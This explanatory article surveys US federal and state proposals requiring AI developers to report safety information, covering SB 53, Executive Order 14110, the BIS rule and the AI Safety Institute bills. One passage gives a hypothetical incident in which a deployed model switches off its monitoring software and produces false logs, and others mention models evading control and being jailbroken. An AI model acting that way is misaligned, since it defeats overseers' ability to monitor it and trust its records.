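# Mandatory safety reporting for AI developers in the United States: federal and state proposals and why few became law

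## What AI safety reporting is and who could require it

In AI safety reporting, companies that build AI models disclose what their models can do, how the companies manage the risks, and what has gone wrong. In the United States, the debate centers on frontier models, which are general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude) trained with more than a set amount of computation. As of December 2026, three states have passed laws requiring developers of these models to report, but Congress has not.

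California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York followed that December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026. The Illinois law's duties phase in between January 2027 and January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

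House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. None had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

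### The four duties

Most of the measures combine some or all of four duties. The broadest is to publish a frontier AI framework, a developer's written account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. If a company worries that a future model could walk an amateur through making a pathogen, its framework would name the test for that ability, the result that counts as dangerous, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model that reaches that result. The developer chooses all three. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address but sets no pass mark, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws.

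A developer publishes a transparency report for each model at release. The report might state that the model came out on March 3, handles 40 languages, produces text and images, and suits programming and office work. A larger company would add that the model scored below the danger threshold in the company's framework when tested for bioweapons assistance, and that an outside laboratory ran some of the tests. Developers usually call these reports system cards or model cards, and California accepts them as compliance.

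Developers send incident reports to the government. For example, a developer might discover that a model already in use has been switching off its monitoring software and producing false logs, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In California, the company would have 15 days to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

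The fourth duty is to submit to an independent audit, in which an outside party checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law. If the developer has promised in its framework to test for hacking ability before every release, the auditor asks for the test records and compares their dates with the release date. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, and it requires one every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended.

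An audit of this sort differs from a third-party evaluation, in which outside experts test the model itself. A company could fully follow a weak framework, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. California and New York require neither. Developers there only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. In 2026, California passed separate laws that set up a state-recognized scheme for independent AI verification, as Connecticut and Virginia had done. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) treats these as general AI auditing laws, and they are not part of SB 53.

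*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Requiring reports, rather than setting safety standards outright, is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the results, and government checks their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. California's SB 53 leaves outside checks optional, so the state has so far relied more on company disclosures than on verifying them.

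### Training compute and the figure 10^26

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that turn an input into an output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

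That figure, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is the usual American compute threshold. It measures total operations rather than operations per second. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a leading AI chip in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses, introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy, and the state laws kept it. The European Union set its threshold for "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25.

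Compute appeals to legislators as a way to decide which models a law covers because more of it has tended to produce more capable models and because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues, it is relatively easy to measure. A company can also estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition is closer to what people care about, but a developer cannot know where its model ranks until the model exists, and the rankings keep changing.

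Revenue and spending tests are meant to spare small firms. California imposes its heavier duties only on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses spending instead. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million across all their models in the preceding 12 months. CSIS suspects that the low $5 million threshold is aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million.

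DeepSeek is also the standard example of what a compute threshold misses. Its models fell below 10^26 in late 2025, yet the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to federal tests that found them far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (to talk out of their safeguards) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. There are also ways to build a frontier-level model while staying under the line. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes, identified four:

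- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing components of other models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more computation while the model is answering.

California counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer cannot avoid the requirements by splitting its training into stages. Computation used to answer prompts does not count.

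The number of models above the threshold is uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 at 2 in April 2025, with about 30 above 10^25, and forecast between 45 and 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. CSIS, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more above 10^25. The total above 10^25 should have risen between the two counts, but the later one is lower, so it is probably an undercount. If the CSIS count were complete, California's heavier duties would apply only to OpenAI and xAI.

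Fixed thresholds can also become obsolete. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft of the California report, gives this warning while defending thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend whether to change them, taking into account whether people outside the company can verify who is covered. For now, the most defensible use of compute is as a first screen to select models for closer examination, with other tests used to judge danger.

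### What counts as catastrophic

The laws confine most of the reporting to catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information already publicly available elsewhere in similar form does not count.

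Many harms fall outside this definition. A thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would cause total losses above the threshold, but they would not count because they are not one incident. Biased hiring software, a chatbot that harms one teenager and large-scale election propaganda are left to other laws. The European rules are broader, and CSIS lists violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental harm among the incidents that developers must report there. American legislators have kept to a short list of extreme events, which makes the duty lighter but means that a year without a reportable incident would be little evidence about everyday harm.

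### The legal routes

An executive order is the quickest way to require reports, because the president can issue one without a vote. But it directs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power. A later president can also revoke it. An agency rule is more durable, but the agency must find its authority in a statute, normally publishes a draft and takes public comments, and may have to defend the final rule in court.

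A single act of Congress can create new duties, new penalties and a new regulator. It must pass both chambers and be signed by the president, unless Congress overrides a veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate.

States can legislate on their own. A state's laws bind companies that do business there, and a frontier developer is unlikely to stop doing business in California, New York and Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that those three states' laws, which are largely alike, already amount to a de facto national standard.

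Agencies can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a wider framework for such access, but CSIS notes that it is also voluntary.

The state laws are at risk of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Preemption follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left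 no room for the states.

How much state law a federal statute preempts depends on its wording. Federal minimum wage law lets states set a higher minimum, while federal airline law bars states from regulating fares at all. Congress can also limit how long preemption lasts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do this.

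A president cannot preempt state law merely by announcing a policy against it, so President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws instead created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to restrict federal funds.

### What developers already published voluntarily

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have internal and external testers probe new models for dangerous behavior before release, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish a report on the capabilities, limits and appropriate uses of each significant new model. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and they included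 no penalty for breaking them.

Anthropic then published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Also in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul; CSIS counts 20 signatories.

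So two of the four duties, frameworks and release reports, were industry practice before any state required them. The California legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, but judged that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. Outside graders had reached a similar view. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that 3 of 7 firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. On a separate tracker of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both sets of grades reflect the graders' own standards, but that doesn't easily explain the gap between firms. The case for a mandate is partly that some firms lag behind and partly that any company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. *Regulating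 the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Developers had much less of a voluntary practice of filing incident reports by a deadline or undergoing compliance audits, so a mandate adds the most in these areas. Industry has since moved toward audits. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed an accord under which each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them and form a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves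 open the possibility of writing these steps into law later.

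## The 2023 executive order that required reports to the Commerce Department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the White House commitments. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, ranks it as the third-longest executive order ever, at just under 20,000 words, and counts 136 deliverables. Most of these were instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to impose duties on private companies, so part of what developers had promised voluntarily became mandatory.

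### What section 4.2 required

The government's official journal carries the order's text as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

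- any current or planned training of such a model, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them from being stolen;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to fix the problems the tests revealed.

The order left red-teaming standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that soon housed the new AI Safety Institute. Until NIST published its guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. A developer that had never tested for bioweapons assistance therefore had no result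 to report. Twenty state attorneys general, whom Chilson cites, read the section as also forcing companies to run tests that federal regulations prescribed. The interim wording doesn't support that reading, although the wording that would apply after NIST's guidance is more ambiguous.

Under the order, a company planning to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to tell the Commerce Department about the training run in advance and explain how it protected the model's weights from intruders. If a later test showed the model giving useful advice on growing a pathogen, the company would have to report that result and any retraining it did in response. It would not have to publish any of this, and the order did not let the department block the model's release on the basis of the report.

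"Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. California's SB 53 later covered many of the same risks.

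### The interim thresholds

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's general threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations of training compute. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold, according to *The AI Executive Order* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm also cites a press report of a briefing where a Biden official said the threshold was meant to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

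For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. A specialized model can presumably become dangerous in its field with far less computation than a chatbot needs.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

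A cluster exactly at that capacity could reach the general model threshold in

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. That assumes every chip runs at its theoretical maximum throughout. At 40% of the maximum, a more realistic rate for a large training run, it would take about 29 days.

In 2023, a cluster would have needed about 50,500 of Nvidia's H100s, then a leading AI chip, to reach the threshold at the chip's advertised speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed halves and the cluster would have needed about 101,000 chips. A company with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of the lower speed could still train a model past 10^26 operations in just under ten months, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster.

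Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, particularly if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government. Nvidia had already designed chips that fell just under the limit in export controls.

### The January 2024 survey

The 90-day deadline fell on January 28, 2024. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that her department was using the Defense Production Act "to do a survey" of companies training large language models, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation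 models.

In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the White House openly listed among the order's achievements that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" developers to report safety test results. But Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) found in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that by July 2024 the Commerce Department had published no rule or notice about the requirement and almost no detail beyond the order itself.

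### The September 2024 proposed rule

The survey had been a single request. On September 11, more than ten months after the order, BIS proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), and it took comments until October 11. The proposed rule would have required a company to email BIS every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a qualifying cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

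BIS would then send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to respond. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. For example, a company that last reported a training run on July 15, 2025 would have had to keep sending confirmations until April 15, 2027.

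The questions had to cover training, weights and red-team results, the three subjects listed in the order. BIS added a fourth, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The notice cites section 4.2 for all four, but the order contains only the first three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about almost anything relevant to safety, including accidents, although the rule didn't require developers to report an accident within a set time after it happened.

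BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. The minimum network speed would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and computing capacity would be measured without sparsity. Machines would no longer have to be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in China.

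BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. An agency has an incentive to estimate low, but even several times that would be a small burden for a company able to buy tens of thousands of AI chips.

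The answers would have been confidential because the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Outside researchers can check what developers publish under the state laws, but under the federal system only officials would have known if a company's account of its testing lacked detail.

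Under the Defense Production Act, willfully failing to provide the required information is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Neither the order nor the proposed rule added a penalty. The fine would be small for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison might matter more to its executives.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain what it needed for defense from private industry. The president can use it to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders or to subsidize factories. The 2023 executive order invoked the act without naming a provision. Lawyers on both sides of the dispute identified section 705 as the relevant one, which lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise"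 as he judges necessary or appropriate to administer the act.

Republicans objected early. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, criticized Biden for applying the act to AI developers but not using it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Representative Nancy Mace warned of a "dangerous precedent" when she opened the March 2024 hearing at which Chilson testified, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

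Chilson argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency power for increasing production, and that there was neither an emergency nor a shortage. He said that AI capabilities were advancing quickly without government help, and that the order would, if anything, discourage production by adding requirements for the largest models. He also argued that a president could not use a general reference to the act to regulate an industry while Congress was considering its own AI bills.

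Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information only to carry out the act, so each demand needs a clear connection to the supply of goods and services for national defense. She takes this "nexus" test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1990s case in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton under a similarly broad procurement law. She adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. On this view, the reports were groundwork for regulating AI, which is not a purpose of the act.

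The government's defenders could cite the text of section 705, which, as Bullock and colleagues note, does not require a national emergency. At most, the information must be relevant to national defense, which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock and colleagues also reject the distinction between production and safety, because testing is part of making any sophisticated product. In 2018, BIS used section 705 to survey suppliers for the C-17 military aircraft and devoted more than ten pages of its report to spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

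BIS explained the connection to defense in its proposed rule. It said that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, and that the government needed to know which models would be available, reliable and hard to hack. The government also needed to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. This answers part of Mehra's objection. Several of the aims she quotes as too remote from defense, such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of purpose, while Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure.

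The permanence of the reporting duty is the hardest part to defend. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, including an assessment of the American AI sector in 1994. Bullock and colleagues, who generally think the order was lawful, concede that indefinite reporting was unusual. They also cite President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and Congress, in the act's policy statement, directs departments responsible for defense purchasing to "continuously assess" domestic industry in peacetime as well as in emergencies. But that passage is about whether industry can meet production needs, which is a narrower question than whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

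The January survey was therefore fairly secure legally, while the quarterly system was more open to challenge because its fourth topic was open-ended. The major questions argument looks weaker if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was even roughly right, though a court might still have objected to such a novel use of the act. Even Mehra, a leading critic, accepts that the president could compel some reporting. She thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of the disagreement was therefore over how closely a particular demand had to relate to defense.

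No court settled the matter. Nobody had sued by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and the order lasted only six more months.

### Revocation and what remains

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. BIS had proposed a rule to carry out the order's instruction, but the rule was still not final when AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recorded its status in November 2024. The revocation removed that instruction. The comment period had ended 101 days before the inauguration, which left little time to finish a contested rule.

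Some companies filed reports. The proposed rule refers to "companies that completed the survey" and would have excused them from repeating what they had already submitted. It does not state how many there were or what they disclosed, and the public is unlikely to find out because of the act's confidentiality provision. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether officials learned anything from the survey that developers had not already published, or whether it changed how any company handled a model.

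Trump's revocation did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act. While the act remains in force, a president can order another survey without new legislation, although Congress renews the act only for limited periods. Biden's order also set a precedent for applying the act to AI. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, apparently under the much stronger power to direct companies' production. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but did not make every demand under the act lawful.

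## Bills to give the US AI Safety Institute a legal mandate

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report test results, but the government also needed people who could test models themselves. In November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new office inside NIST. Because the Commerce Department had created the institute without a statute, a later secretary could rename it, change its work or close it without asking Congress.

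The institute also had no power over companies. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover the other frontier developers. Later that year, AISI and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, in areas including biology and hacking.

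AISI's guidance was voluntary too. A July 2024 draft advised developers to estimate a model's potential for misuse before training it and to release it only once they had that risk under control.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178 on April 18, 2024. Her main partner was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists four Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema as the bill's sponsors. The Democrats included Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who controlled which bills reached the Senate floor.

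The bill would have written AISI into law as part of NIST. The institute would have helped companies and federal agencies work out how to assess AI systems, and would have had testbeds, facilities where experts can examine a model under controlled conditions. The bill also covered research and international cooperation on standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee summary, it defined technical terms such as red-teaming and watermarking, which agencies had been using loosely.

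All of this was optional for developers. In the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), as the committee reported it, the title that establishes the institute opens with the word "voluntary," which covers the standards, evaluation tools and testbeds. If a developer found that its new model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, it could have brought the model to a testbed and followed the institute's advice on whether to release it. But the bill didn't require the developer to do either or to report the finding, so the institute would have had no means of learning about it if the developer stayed silent.

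The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, after replacing the original text with a substitute from Cantwell and Young. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) points out that the substitute required "the Director" to establish the institute but did not specify which director. The drafters presumably meant NIST's director, but the section on testbeds used the same word for the director of the National Science Foundation.

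### The AI Advancement and Reliability Act

The House bill, H.R. 9497, was narrower. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on September 9, 2024 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on September 11, according to Tech Policy Press, so there is no record of how each member voted.

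H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, would have created a center to conduct research and evaluation with the help of a consortium of outside organizations. The center's subjects included safety, robustness and resilience, though the bill's title did not mention safety. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the bill would have authorized $10 million. It also would have extended from 2027 to 2029 NIST's power to hire people with critical expertise outside the normal federal process. The hiring provision may have mattered as much as the money, since AISI was competing for staff with the companies whose models it tested.

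Like the Senate bill, H.R. 9497 would have protected the center from a hostile commerce secretary by establishing it in statute, but would not have let it require tests or penalize developers that refused them. The center's guidance would have remained voluntary.

The companies whose systems the center would test supported the bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and Scale AI as endorsers, along with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted much stricter rules. The bill imposed no obligations on any of these endorsers, and broad support is easier to gather for a bill of that kind.

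### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

One Senate bill combined standards with compulsory reports. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, in November 2023. It directed NIST to work on standards for tracing the origin of online content and for detecting unexpected behavior in AI systems.

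As introduced, the bill required organizations that deployed "high-impact" systems to report to the Commerce Department on each system's design and safety plans before putting it into use, and again every year. These were systems that help decide who gets housing, a job, credit, health care or similar necessities. Stricter rules covered "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure. Their operators would have had to assess the risks and certify compliance with federal testing standards. The department could have fined violators up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, and barred operators that intentionally broke the rules from deploying critical-impact systems.

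S. 3312 would have required a company that sold tenant-screening software to report, but it would not have required a company to report merely because it was training the world's most powerful general-purpose model. The reporting requirement made the bill tougher than either authorizing bill, but it addressed a different problem from Executive Order 14110 and the later state laws. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, at the same meeting as S. 4178.

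### Why the bills lapsed

None of the three bills received a floor vote. They expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, because both chambers must pass a bill before the end of the two-year Congress in which it is introduced.

The main opposition came from Republicans. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wanted to cut back the diversity programs in S. 4178. He had also argued that Washington should regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and AISI was closely associated with that order, although its existence did not depend on it.

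Supporters tried to show that the institute was not a partisan project. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the institute by the end of the year. The Information Technology Industry Council organized the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Other countries were setting up their own institutes, and the signatories did not want the United States to lose influence over international standards.

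By then supporters had little time. Passing a bill on its own in the Senate takes either days of floor time or the consent of every senator, so they tried to attach the authorization to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, but the negotiators left it out. The Senate passed the defense bill on December 18, the same day that the Commerce Committee formally reported S. 4178, almost five months after approving it. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that S. 4178 went onto the Senate's calendar that day, with 16 days of the Congress left. The budget office also sent the House its estimate for H.R. 9497 that day.

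The leading developers asked Congress to pass these two bills, so industry lobbying doesn't explain their failure. Opposition from a few senators and a crowded calendar were enough to stop them. The November election probably ended any remaining chance of passage. Republicans were about to take over the Senate and the White House, and they had little reason to make a Biden-era office permanent in the last weeks of his term.

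### From AISI to CAISI

Because the AI Safety Institute had no statutory mandate, the new administration could change it by announcement. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security."

The new remit kept more of the old work than the statement suggested. CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and would make voluntary agreements with developers. Its evaluations would focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would put new emphasis on assessing foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and on resisting what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

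The agreements survived, and the number of developers with one grew from two in 2024 to five. The voluntary approach has succeeded in the narrow sense that more developers now give the government early access.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

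Control of CAISI has meanwhile shifted toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics cited by ABC News fear the White House could soften the center's findings to please industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

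In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some technical work continues. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test the company Scale developed to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry.

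A law like H.R. 9497 would have prevented only some of this. It would have required the center to exist, so a secretary could not have abolished it. But Congress would still have had to fund it every year, and its director could still have left.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, after the appearance of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) calls the order "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow AI innovation.

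The text of the order, which the White House published, gave agencies 60 days to do two things. The first was to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

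- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

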